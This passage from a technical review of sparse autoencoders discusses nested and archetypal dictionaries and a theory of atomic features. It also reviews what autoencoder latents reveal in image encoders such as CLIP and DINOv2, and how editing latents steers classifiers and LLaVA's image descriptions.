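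Nested dictionaries are also prone to hedging. The smallest dictionary is a very narrow autoencoder, so training again tilts its dog latent towards beagles. Hedging adds some "beagle" to the dog latent's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts some. *Feature Hedging* proposes balancing the two errors by multiplying the loss of each nested dictionary by its own coefficient. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a coefficient of 0.25 on the inner dictionary's loss gave an almost perfect result.

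They then trained autoencoders with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents, on Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary's weight was 0.75 times that of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. This weighting beat both the ordinary and the equally weighted Matryoshka design on three measures, including how well a few latents could detect a concept. Higher weights on the inner dictionaries did better on a test of removing misleading correlations, but the researchers could not explain why. They doubt that one set of weights can suit every group of features.

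Nested dictionaries suit image encoders because many visual categories form hierarchies. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a Matryoshka autoencoder for CLIP. They also wanted to avoid the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty and the fixed number of active latents in TopK.

### Directions tied to the data

Archetypal autoencoders address instability by restricting where decoder directions can lie. An ordinary decoder direction can point anywhere, even to a region that contains no activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each one to lie in the convex hull of real activations, which means that it must be a weighted average of them:

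Dᵢ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are activations from the data, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A relaxed version lets the directions move slightly outside the hull.

The constraint made dictionaries for large vision models more stable across runs because it limits the directions each run can learn. Combined with TopK, the relaxed version also learned separate latents for a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws, a finer division than plain TopK gave.

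Stability doesn't make a dictionary atomic, however. In the beagle example, the activations are (1, 0) for other dogs, (1, 1) for beagles and (0, 0) for images without dogs. Every weighted average of these contains at least as much "dog" as "beagle", so the constraint rules out the pure beagle direction, (0, 1). The nearest direction it allows is (1, 1), which is also the one absorption produces. The constraint would lead every run to this same direction, which mixes the two features.

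### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single correct dictionary could exist despite all this variation. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with M directions in total and at most K active at a time, and call these directions atoms. Under this assumption, they prove that the atoms are unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary of this kind can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K directions at a time, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K of them for some activations.

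The theorem assumes that atoms occur in all combinations and at varying strengths. This excludes the nine coloured shapes, which look like a counterexample because they need only one latent at a time, while separate colours and shapes need two. A single "blue square" latent has a fixed ratio of blue to square, so it can't represent both a faintly blue square and a strongly blue one.

Real autoencoders have fewer latents than M and reconstruct only approximately. For these, Peng's group prove what they call the recovery principle: as a dictionary grows, it recovers more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. An autoencoder with m latents is certain to recover atom i if

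pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², it covers at most about 360 atoms for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Autoencoders recovered a much larger share in the group's simulations. The proof also requires the autoencoder to allow exactly K active latents, the true number.

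A second theorem extends the result to hierarchies and suggests that splitting is temporary. Peng and colleagues use the example of "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent available for these features, the autoencoder learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn each feature separately. A general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should therefore return when the dictionary grows further.

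They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Using about 90 million texts, the group trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents and checked three predictions:

- **Common latents should persist as dictionaries grow.** Of the decoder directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% for the Google model and 69% for the Nvidia model had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
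- **Different training data should give overlapping dictionaries.** Across five mixtures of texts, pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For PCA, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%, so similar data alone don't explain the overlap.
- **Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific latents.** The group measured how well single latents identified the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the groups that species belong to. At every level of these hierarchies, average performance was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

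In some cases a general latent did disappear and return. These are the shares of words on which the best latent for "starts with a" fired in the Google model:

| Latents | Words in "ah-" | "ab-" | "ap-" | "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The smaller dictionaries allowed 32 active latents per text and the largest allowed 128. When Peng's group allowed 128 for every dictionary, the dip in the middle vanished. Too low an L0 may therefore cause much of the splitting, which fits the finding in *A is for Absorption* that absorption is more common at low L0. It may also explain why that study saw absorption increase with dictionary size. Most of its autoencoders penalized every active latent, so keeping a latent inactive always reduced the penalty, whereas TopK doesn't create this incentive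 if it allows enough active latents.

These results count against the view that larger dictionaries only divide the same material more finely, but they don't refute the evidence on seeds. When Peng and colleagues changed the seed for the Google model, 92% of directions matched with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768, the same decline with size that Paulo and Belrose had found. According to the theory, the unmatched latents result from rarer atoms that the dictionary is still too small to recover. Persistent latents did tend to be the more frequent ones, at least in the larger dictionaries, which supports this explanation. But the explanation is hard to refute, because one can always claim that an unstable latent would become stable in a larger dictionary.

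Finding a matching latent in another dictionary also doesn't prove that a latent is an atom, because both autoencoders could make the same mistake, such as merging features that nearly always occur together. When the group broke the latents of smaller dictionaries into parts, they used the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so the analysis could not show whether those latents would break down further.

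The choice of models also limits the conclusions. An embedding model's vector summarises a whole text, while the instability in Pythia and Llama appeared in intermediate layers, where each token has its own activation. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next, and no one has yet tested their three predictions on the patch tokens of an image encoder.

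## What sparse autoencoders find in image encoders

An autoencoder takes in lists of numbers, so it works the same way whether they come from text or pictures. With pictures, people interpret the latents differently and choose different activations to train on.

### From words to patches

In a language model, each activation belongs to a token that a person can read, so the tokens that activate a latent often suggest a label by themselves. An image patch of 16 × 16 pixels may show part of a leaf or a piece of sky and mean little on its own, so researchers have to look at whole images to work out what the highlighted patches have in common. This may be a texture or a kind of lighting that has no everyday name.

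Class labels can partly take the place of words. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an autoencoder called PatchSAE, with 49,152 latents, on the eleventh of twelve layers of CLIP. For each latent, they added up its values on its top images separately for each ImageNet class, turned these sums into shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and computed the label entropy:

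H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A latent that is active on a single class scores 0, and one that is equally active on ten classes scores ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Latents with low scores usually responded to a specific class. Some latents with high scores responded to a visual style that many classes share. Others had no pattern that the group could recognise, and most of these fired rarely and weakly. One latent responded to the printed word "milk", which an object label would not reveal.

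Neighbouring patches also repeat each other far more than neighbouring words do. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, most patches may be nearly identical sky, and training on all of them would use most of the computation on backgrounds. Researchers therefore often train on a sample of patches. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) sampled ten positions per image, favouring positions with large activations. Because of this repetition, 50 active patches in one image are also much weaker evidence for a feature's label than one active patch in each of 50 images.

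### CLS tokens or patch tokens

Training on CLS tokens gives one activation per image instead of one per patch. The resulting latents describe the image as a whole, but they cannot show where in the image something is, and they may miss smaller objects. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the CLS token represents the main object in an image well, but that other objects are easier to identify from the patch tokens that cover them.

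Patch tokens show where in an image a latent is active. Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on both class and patch tokens and compared two pictures of hens in different settings. One latent was active on the hen in both pictures, while others responded to things that appeared in only one, such as a net. To summarise a whole image, they counted the patches on which each latent exceeded a small threshold. This method gives larger things higher ranks, so a latent for grass that covers 60 patches will outrank one for an eye that covers two.

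The location where a latent is active can also be misleading, because by the last layers every patch token contains information from the rest of the image. A latent that is active on a dog's back could be responding to the fur in that patch or to the presence of a dog. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) developed a test to distinguish these cases. They started from the known fact that in large vision transformers, a few patch tokens, often in plain background areas, have much longer vectors than the rest. Earlier research had found that these outlier tokens lose detail about their own patch and hold information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues noticed that the outliers move to different places when the image shifts by one patch.

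They applied the same shift to individual latents. For the Base-sized CLIP model, they resized each image to a grid of 15 × 15 patches and cut out two overlapping crops of 14 × 14, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share 169 patches with identical pixels, but the position and surroundings of each shared patch differ. They then compared maps of where each latent was active in the two crops. The score is the average distance the activity in one map would have to move to match the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared area and averaged over the latent's five top images. If all the activity stays on the same content, the score is 0. If it moves by three patches, the score is 3 / (13 × √2) ≈ 0.16.

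Most latents had low scores, and a smaller group had clearly higher ones. A cut-off of 0.14 separated 17,329 local latents from 7,247 global ones. In two larger CLIP models, 15% and 32% of the latents were global. In the Base model, the global latents were about 50 times as active on outlier tokens as on other patches.

To find out what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained new linear classifiers on what remained. These are the results for the Base model and for a Large model that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels:

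| Model and latents removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, none | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| Base, global | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| Base, local | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| Large, none | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| Large, global | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| Large, local | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

The segmentation score measures how well the predicted outlines of objects and surfaces overlap with the true ones, so higher is better. Removing the local latents severely damaged segmentation in both models and made depth estimates worse. But classification improved in the Large model without the local latents, so the global ones must contain enough information to identify the class.

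The comparison has two weaknesses. The local group is more than twice as large as the global one, so removing it takes away more. In the depth test, the classifier also received the unaltered CLS token, which could have made up for the loss of the global latents. But the same division into local and global latents appeared in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and a transformer trained on labelled images, and removing the local latents harmed segmentation and depth estimation in all of them. So for a substantial minority of the latents in a patch-level dictionary, the highlighted patches are a poor guide to what the latent responds to.

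### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it has no CLS token, and each of its layers produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. It is a useful test case because researchers had already described many of its neurons, so Gorton could compare the autoencoders' latents with those neurons. She trained autoencoders on five early layers, with expansion factors from 2 to 8.

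The best-studied neurons in these layers are the curve detectors, but they don't cover every orientation. Gorton showed the network artificial curves at many orientations and radii. Some of the sparse autoencoder's latents responded almost exactly as the known neurons did, and others responded strongly to curves at the orientations those neurons don't cover.

This is better evidence than top images, because the orientation of every artificial curve is known exactly. However, orientation varies continuously, so a larger dictionary can always divide the circle more finely. The new latents show that the layer's activations distinguish the intermediate orientations, but they don't show that each orientation is a separate unit in the network's computation.

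Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Three latents accounted for most of its activity. Two responded to one curve each, and the third responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent's highest value fell and the single-curve latents' values increased. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that how cleanly an autoencoder separates the two curves depends on the choice of λ.

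Other neurons could be decomposed in similar ways. One neuron, which earlier researchers had been unable to categorise, split into latents for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and more complex patterns. Another, which responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. Gorton believes these examples are typical but did not test this systematically. She also trained on only one of several parallel branches in two of the layers, and her later experiments suggested that many features are spread across branches.

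### CLIP compared with DINOv2

CLIP learned from captioned images and DINOv2 from images alone, so comparing their latents might show what language adds. Stevens and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each model's patch tokens and looked for CLIP latents that represent something more abstract than appearance.

They found several latents for countries. One for Brazil responded to the Rio de Janeiro skyline, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. One for Germany responded to the Brandenburg Gate but not to the Belgian flag, which looks similar to the German one. One for the United States responded to a portrait of George Washington but not to one of Louis XIV. Another latent responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes.

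Stevens and colleagues then searched the DINOv2 dictionary for the closest equivalents of the Brazilian and accident latents. The best candidate for Brazil fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The best candidate for accidents missed some of the examples, and its top images did not show crashes. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns from captions to group images that look different but mean the same thing, whereas DINOv2 represents visual parts, such as crumpled metal, separately. They suggest this could explain why some systems that answer questions about images work better with both encoders than with one.

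The explanation is plausible, but the group's evidence is a few hand-picked examples. They judged the latents by eye and chose their training settings the same way. Each search started from a CLIP latent, so it could only find concepts that DINOv2 seemed to lack.

A missing latent is also weak evidence of missing knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs that had no latent in even its largest dictionary. In language models, retraining the autoencoder with only a different random seed replaces many of the latents, so another run might find a latent for Brazil in DINOv2. Even if DINOv2 lacks the concept, the reason could be its training images, since CLIP learned from a different and larger collection. Stevens and colleagues later edited latents to test what they do. Those experiments give stronger evidence about individual latents but do not settle the comparison between the models.

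### One dictionary for several encoders

A dictionary that several models share avoids the search for equivalents. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 6,144 latents on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (an image-text encoder like CLIP) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder weights and decoder directions, but the latents are common to all three. At every training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations and uses the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of all three models for the same images:

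L = ‖a₁ − â₁‖ + ‖a₂ − â₂‖ + ‖a₃ − â₃‖

It then updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. One model's activations must be enough to predict the others', whereas a crosscoder's encoder combines activations from all its sources. Training therefore favors latents for properties that all three models represent.

Reconstruction across models was more accurate than predicting the average activation, but less accurate than reconstruction within one model. The group then measured how evenly each latent's activity was divided among the models, from 0 (it fires in only one model) to 1 (it fires equally often in all three). More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1. Another cluster scored around 0.6. A latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third would score ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63.

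A latent can fire equally often in all three models but on different patches. When a latent fired in DINOv2, it also fired on the same patch in both other models 27% of the time on average. The figure was 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the supervised transformer. For roughly the hundred latents that contributed most to the reconstruction, the figure was 50% to 80%. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most widely shared, and report a correlation of 0.63 between how often a latent fires in all three models at once and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. But part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because both numbers rise when a latent is active more often.

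They also compared the shared dictionary with separate ones for each model. After pairing the directions as well as possible, 38% of the supervised transformer's directions had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They take the low overlap as a sign that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model can also differ in most of their latents, so they would also need to measure the overlap between two separate dictionaries for each encoder.

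Few latents fired for only one model. Those exclusive to DINOv2 captured features that the other models seem to lack. Some followed lines that converge towards a vanishing point. Others responded to scenes tilted to the left or right, to groups of objects at different distances, or to the corners and top faces of box-shaped objects. DINOv2's training on different crops and hidden patches may explain these geometric latents. Some of SigLIP's exclusive latents responded both to a thing and to written text about it.

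### The DINOv2 dictionary

Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 is the most detailed inventory of a single image encoder. It has 32,000 latents, of which 8 are active for each of an image's 261 tokens, or about 2,100 active values per image. The group used the archetypal design, in which each direction is a weighted average of cluster centres, with 128,000 centres computed from 1.4 million ImageNet images. The reconstruction explains over 88% of the variance.

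Their main question was which latents different tasks depend on. DINOv2 does not perform tasks by itself, so researchers train a linear layer to read the answer from its activations. For one output, such as the class "rabbit", this layer has a list of weights w, and the score is the dot product of w with the activation. Replacing the activation by its reconstruction gives

score ≈ z₁(w·D₁) + z₂(w·D₂) + … + z_c(w·D_c)

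Each latent makes its own contribution, so its importance for the output is

importance of latent i = (average of zᵢ) × (w·Dᵢ)

For example, suppose a latent has the value 2 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, and its direction has a dot product of 3 with w. Its average value is 0.02, so its importance is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. A latent that always has the value 0.5, with a dot product of 0.1, has nearly the same importance, 0.05. Fel and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear outputs, this measure is the best possible under standard tests, which remove or add latents in order of importance and track the output. The measure cannot account for information in the 12% of variance that the reconstruction misses. Because it averages over all tokens, a latent that is decisive for a few unusual images can also score low.

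Classification used the widest range of latents, segmentation used fewer and depth estimation used the fewest. This may partly reflect the number of outputs, since the ImageNet classifier has 1,000. The directions of the 100 most important latents for each task were also more similar to one another than those of random latents.

**Classification.** For many classes, the most important latents included some for objects and their parts, and one that fired almost everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these last ones "Elsewhere" latents. Unlike a background detector, the latent for rabbits stops firing when the rabbit is removed from the picture. The group confirmed this dependence by covering random parts of an image and recording the latent's value, using 8,000 versions for each explanation. The value depended most on the region containing the animal, even though the latent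 fired in the patches around it.

Fel and colleagues interpret such a latent as meaning that the image contains a rabbit but this patch does not. They point out that their classifier averages the patch tokens, so spreading evidence over the image could help when something hides part of the animal. Feature absorption could produce the same pattern. Every patch might carry the information that the image contains a rabbit, but on the rabbit itself, more specific latents, such as one for ears, would also encode that information, so the general latent would not activate. The limit of 8 active latents per token would make this more likely. The masking experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the latent would depend on the animal in both. In either case, someone looking at a heat map of the latent could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

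The 50 latents most important for segmentation all fired in a narrow band along the edges of objects. They fired on different things, such as animal ears, the sides of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Their directions also lie close together, which suggests that DINOv2 represents boundaries in a small part of its activation space.

**Depth estimation.** DINOv2 learned from flat images without any depth measurements, yet a linear layer can estimate distance from its activations. To find out how, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways, for example by blurring them or warping their geometry, and recorded how the 100 most important latents for depth reacted. They plotted the reactions in two dimensions and identified three groups:

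| Group | Alterations that affected it most | What the latents respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Warping, keeping only fine detail | Converging lines |
| Shadows | A local blur that removes shadows | Soft changes of light, cast shadows |
| Changes in sharpness | Both kinds of blur | Transitions between detailed and smooth areas |

These groups match cues that people use to judge depth with one eye. The groups overlap, since many latents reacted to several alterations. The perspective group resembles the vanishing-point latents in the shared dictionary that were specific to DINOv2, but Fel worked on both projects, so the two findings are not fully independent.

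Only one latent in the dictionary fires exclusively on DINOv2's CLS token. It fires for every image and probably just marks the token's position. Hundreds fire exclusively on the four register tokens, and those the group inspected respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. A dictionary trained only on patch tokens would have no examples from which to learn these latents.

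### What changes during adaptation and training

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to study how an encoder changes when it is adapted to a new task. Lim and colleagues applied PatchSAE to CLIP before and after adaptation with MaPLe, which adds a few trainable vectors to the inputs of the text and image encoders and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Adaptation improves accuracy on the new task. This could be because the image encoder starts to detect properties it had previously missed, or because the model links properties it already detected to the new classes. Lim and colleagues found mainly the second. The latents' activity changed only slightly, and existing latents could account for most of the gain in accuracy. However, the autoencoder had learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so it had no latents for directions that appear only after adaptation. This makes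 new features harder to detect, which favours the group's result.

Järve and colleagues tracked latents throughout training. They trained a very small vision transformer, with 12 layers and activations of 192 numbers, on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data. At many points during training, they trained a separate autoencoder with 960 latents on the CLS tokens of each layer. They chose CLS tokens because information about the whole image can leak into patch tokens, which would make the patch latents harder to interpret.

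To recognise a latent at another layer or time, they compared how it ranked the same images. They applied the original autoencoder to the other layer's activations, looked for the most similar latent in the autoencoder trained there, and kept the higher of the two correlations. They counted a latent as having "migrated" if the layer where its pattern was clearest shifted by more than one.

Most migration happened early in training and was towards earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where it was strongest. Movement towards deeper layers was rare and never involved more than 4% of the latents from any one layer at any one time. Latents in deep layers settled first. The group counted a latent as class-specific if its activity on every other class was less than half that on its top class. In the checkpoints they examined most closely, class-specific latents rose from 70 of 825 active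 latents (8%) after the first pass to 461 of 1,406 (33%) at the end.

This increase is unsurprising in a network that learns to predict those classes. The migration results come from a single type of small network. Separate autoencoders can also miss a feature that is still present, so some latents may only seem to disappear. Applying the original autoencoder to the other layers reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a feature can persist while its direction changes. Järve and colleagues leave self-supervised training, patch tokens and repeated runs with different seeds for future work.

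## Changing features in image encoders and image generators

Researchers have named most latents in image encoders by looking at the images that activate them most strongly. These images show what activates a latent, but not how the network uses it. A latent could respond only to beagles and still have no effect on whether a classifier predicts "beagle".

In a linear classifier with weights w, a latent's effect on the score depends on w·Dᵢ, the dot product of w and the latent's decoder direction, as in the DINOv2 analysis. The images that activate the latent most strongly depend on its encoder weights, so they can be consistent even if w·Dᵢ is zero and the latent has no effect on the score. Earlier layers have no such simple formula because the layers after them are non-linear, so researchers edit the latent, usually add the reconstruction error back, run the rest of the network and compare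 the outputs.

Setting an active latent to zero tests whether the output for that image depended on it. Raising the latent to a very high value instead tests whether its direction can push the output towards a concept. A value of 100 may do this even if the latent's usual values make no difference.

### Bird markings and sand

Stevens and colleagues edited latents that they had first interpreted from images. They trained a linear classifier to recognise 200 bird species from CLIP's CLS token, which it did with 79.9% accuracy. They then suppressed one latent at a time and checked which species the classifier predicted:

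| Suppressed latent | Original prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| Black "necklace" on the chest | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |

Each newly predicted species resembles the old one but lacks the suppressed marking. This is more convincing than a lost prediction alone, because many large changes to the activations could stop the classifier from predicting "blue jay", but few would make it predict a similar bird without blue feathers. The four cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such edits succeed.

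The same group also trained a linear layer to assign one of 151 classes, such as "sand" or "car", to each of DINOv2's 256 patch tokens. When they suppressed a sand latent on every patch, the layer relabelled the sand as ground or water and left the labels of other regions almost unchanged. Suppressing a grass latent also changed mainly the grass. Some edits were less precise. Suppressing a bed latent caused the layer to label a bedspread "table", and suppressing a car latent also removed a van, so that latent covered more than cars.

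How much the unchanged regions prove depends on the value used. If suppression means setting the latent to zero, nothing changes on patches where it was already inactive, and the edit can reach them only through attention in the remaining layer. A negative value shifts every patch, which makes it a harder test. The software documentation for the project, OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg*, describes such a test. It sets the latent to minus two times its highest observed value and calculates two rates:

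- The target change rate is the share of patches originally labelled with the chosen class that change to another class.
- The other change rate is the share of all remaining patches that change class.

Suppose an image has 40 sand patches, and an edit changes the predictions for 36 of them and for 11 of the other 216 patches. The target change rate is 90%, and the other change rate is about 5%. The test repeats this with random directions and randomly chosen latents, because an edit of this size might change many predictions whatever its direction. Stevens and colleagues describe their published edits as qualitative demonstrations.

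### How many CLIP latents can steer the output

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, estimated how many latents give this kind of control. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on the layers of a Base-sized CLIP model. To test a latent, they set it to 150 on every patch, because higher values made no further difference. They then compared the resulting image vector with the vectors of 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.

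Their steerability score adds up the squared changes in these probabilities. If the edit moves all the probability to n words, with an equal share for each, the score is about

n × (1/n)² = 1/n

One word gives a score of 1 and ten words give 0.1, which was the threshold for calling a latent steerable.

Out of 12,000 latents from one late layer, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 moved all the probability to a single word, as one latent did for "dragon". Another spread it over words related to helicopters, including "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". The score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promotes two synonyms.

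A latent may score low because it has no effect on CLIP's output, because it works only in combination with others, or because the vocabulary lacks a word for what it represents. Joseph and colleagues add that setting a latent to a very high value may produce activations unlike any the network normally computes.

Steering a quarter of the latents (about 12,000) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the neurons in the same layer (192) gave access to about 50. That is roughly one word for every 22 latents and one for every 4 neurons. The latents covered more concepts because there were far more of them, not because a typical latent was easier to steer.

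### Removing misleading cues

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether suppressing latents could correct a model's mistakes. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model had to classify people as male or female without being misled by blond hair. In Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, the model had to tell water birds from land birds regardless of the background.

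To find latents for the misleading cue, the group compared each latent's average value on images with and without it. They set a latent to zero if the difference exceeded a threshold, which they chose on separate validation images. The main measure was accuracy in the worst group, meaning the combination of class and cue on which the model made the most mistakes:

| Test | Original accuracy | Best strict setting | Best relaxed setting |
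|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

In the strict setting, the goal was to maximise both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed setting allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

The gains in the strict setting are small. The worst-group percentages for CelebA all fit a group of 180 images, which would make the improvement six images. The table also shows the best of 12 layers and several autoencoders, which favours lucky results. On Waterbirds, even the relaxed setting left the worst group well below the 50% expected from guessing. Still, applying the same procedure to neurons instead of latents brought almost no improvement on either test, which suggests that the latents isolated the cues better.

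The third test used misleading text. CLIP may classify a photograph of something else as a tiger if someone has written "tiger" on it. The group added text to ImageNet images, looked for latents that became more active, and included others with similar decoder directions. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary. They compared suppressing these latents with Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token before the class name in the text encoder's input. These are the accuracies on three sets of images with misleading text:

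| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppression alone beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one percentage point. Combining the two clearly helped on only one of the three sets. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 percentage points. The overall harm may be greater, because few ImageNet classes require reading, and the suppressed latents may also help CLIP read signs and labels.

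All three tests needed examples with and without the cue. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a label-free alternative called VS2. It strengthens latents already active on an image, so nobody has to specify a concept, but it can help only if those latents are relevant to the task.

### Steering what LLaVA describes

CLIP outputs a single vector, which limits what an edit can reveal. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, produces text. It uses a small network to convert patch tokens from a late layer of CLIP into vectors that a language model can process, then gives the language model these vectors along with the user's question.

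Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, placed a Matryoshka autoencoder with an expansion factor of 64 between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA. To steer the model, they followed three steps:

1. Encode every image token.
2. Set one latent to a chosen value α on all tokens and leave the other latents unchanged.
3. Decode the tokens and pass them to the rest of the model.

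In one example, LLaVA received a plain white image and a request for a short love poem. As the value of a latent for pencils increased, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. For a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

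To measure the effect, they asked LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word. They set a latent to 100 and used CLIP to compare the answer with the latent's 16 top images. They tested 1,000 latents on the white image, and ten latents on each of 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Input | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| ImageNet images | 0.211 | 0.263 |

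For comparison, ImageNet images scored 0.185 on average with a random class name and 0.283 with the correct one, so steering closed about half of the gap between these scores. Pach and colleagues report an improvement of about 22% relative to the unsteered score on the white image.

The latents tested may have been unusually easy to steer. They were the first 1,000 and the first ten, which in a Matryoshka autoencoder belong to the smallest nested dictionary and tend to be the most general. The procedure also doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so imperfect reconstruction could cause some of the changes in the text. But this alone would not move the answer towards the images associated with the changed latent.

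### Removing an object without changing the scene

The similarity scores measure whether LLaVA mentioned the concept, but not what else changed. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 100 photographs in which the target object covered 2% to 30% of the image and tried to remove that object from the model's description. A language model then judged whether the object was gone and whether the new description contained details not in the photograph.

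They tested the method that Pach's group had used, the PatchSAE autoencoder of Lim and colleagues, and their own method, VISTA. VISTA uses an existing autoencoder trained on a language model's text activations. It trains the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model so that this autoencoder can also reconstruct the image tokens. Researchers can then edit an image by adding or subtracting the decoder directions of latents that already have written labels.

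| Method and edited tokens | Removed without invented details | Removed with invented details | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach's method, all tokens | 11 | 84 | 5 |
| Pach's method, object's tokens only | 24 | 23 | 53 |
| PatchSAE, object's tokens only | 5 | 55 | 40 |
| VISTA with DINOv2, object's tokens only | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| VISTA with CLIP, object's tokens only | 18 | 4 | 78 |

Pach's method removed the object in 95 of the 100 photographs, but in 84 of them the new description also included something that wasn't there. Restricting the edit to the object's tokens reduced the invented details but made more than half of the edits fail.

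The failures probably occur because CLIP stores much of its information about an object outside the object's patches. Kravets and colleagues examined models that connected three encoders to the small language model Gemma-2-2B, and found the image token that most strongly activated a latent for an object. This token lay within the object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20% of the time with CLIP. Editing the cat's patches therefore leaves much of CLIP's information about the cat unchanged. Ro and colleagues similarly found that some CLIP latents respond to the whole image rather than to the patch where they are active.

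Kravets and colleagues report that removal improved by 35% over the earlier methods, on a score that gives 2 points for a clean removal and 1 for a removal with invented details. Much of this improvement depends on the encoder, since VISTA with CLIP did considerably worse than Pach's method on all tokens. The text autoencoder also mattered, because 88 of the 100 removals failed when the group trained the connecting layer for DINOv2 without it and applied the same edits.

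Even with VISTA, the language model invented details in about half of the removals. Subtracting a direction does not supply what was behind the object, so the model has to describe patches without clear content. After the group removed a cat from a photograph of a couch, the model described a person sitting there. Replacing one object with another gave cleaner results. VISTA had 59 successes without invented details, compared with 8 for Pach's method on all tokens.

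### Explaining latents by steering

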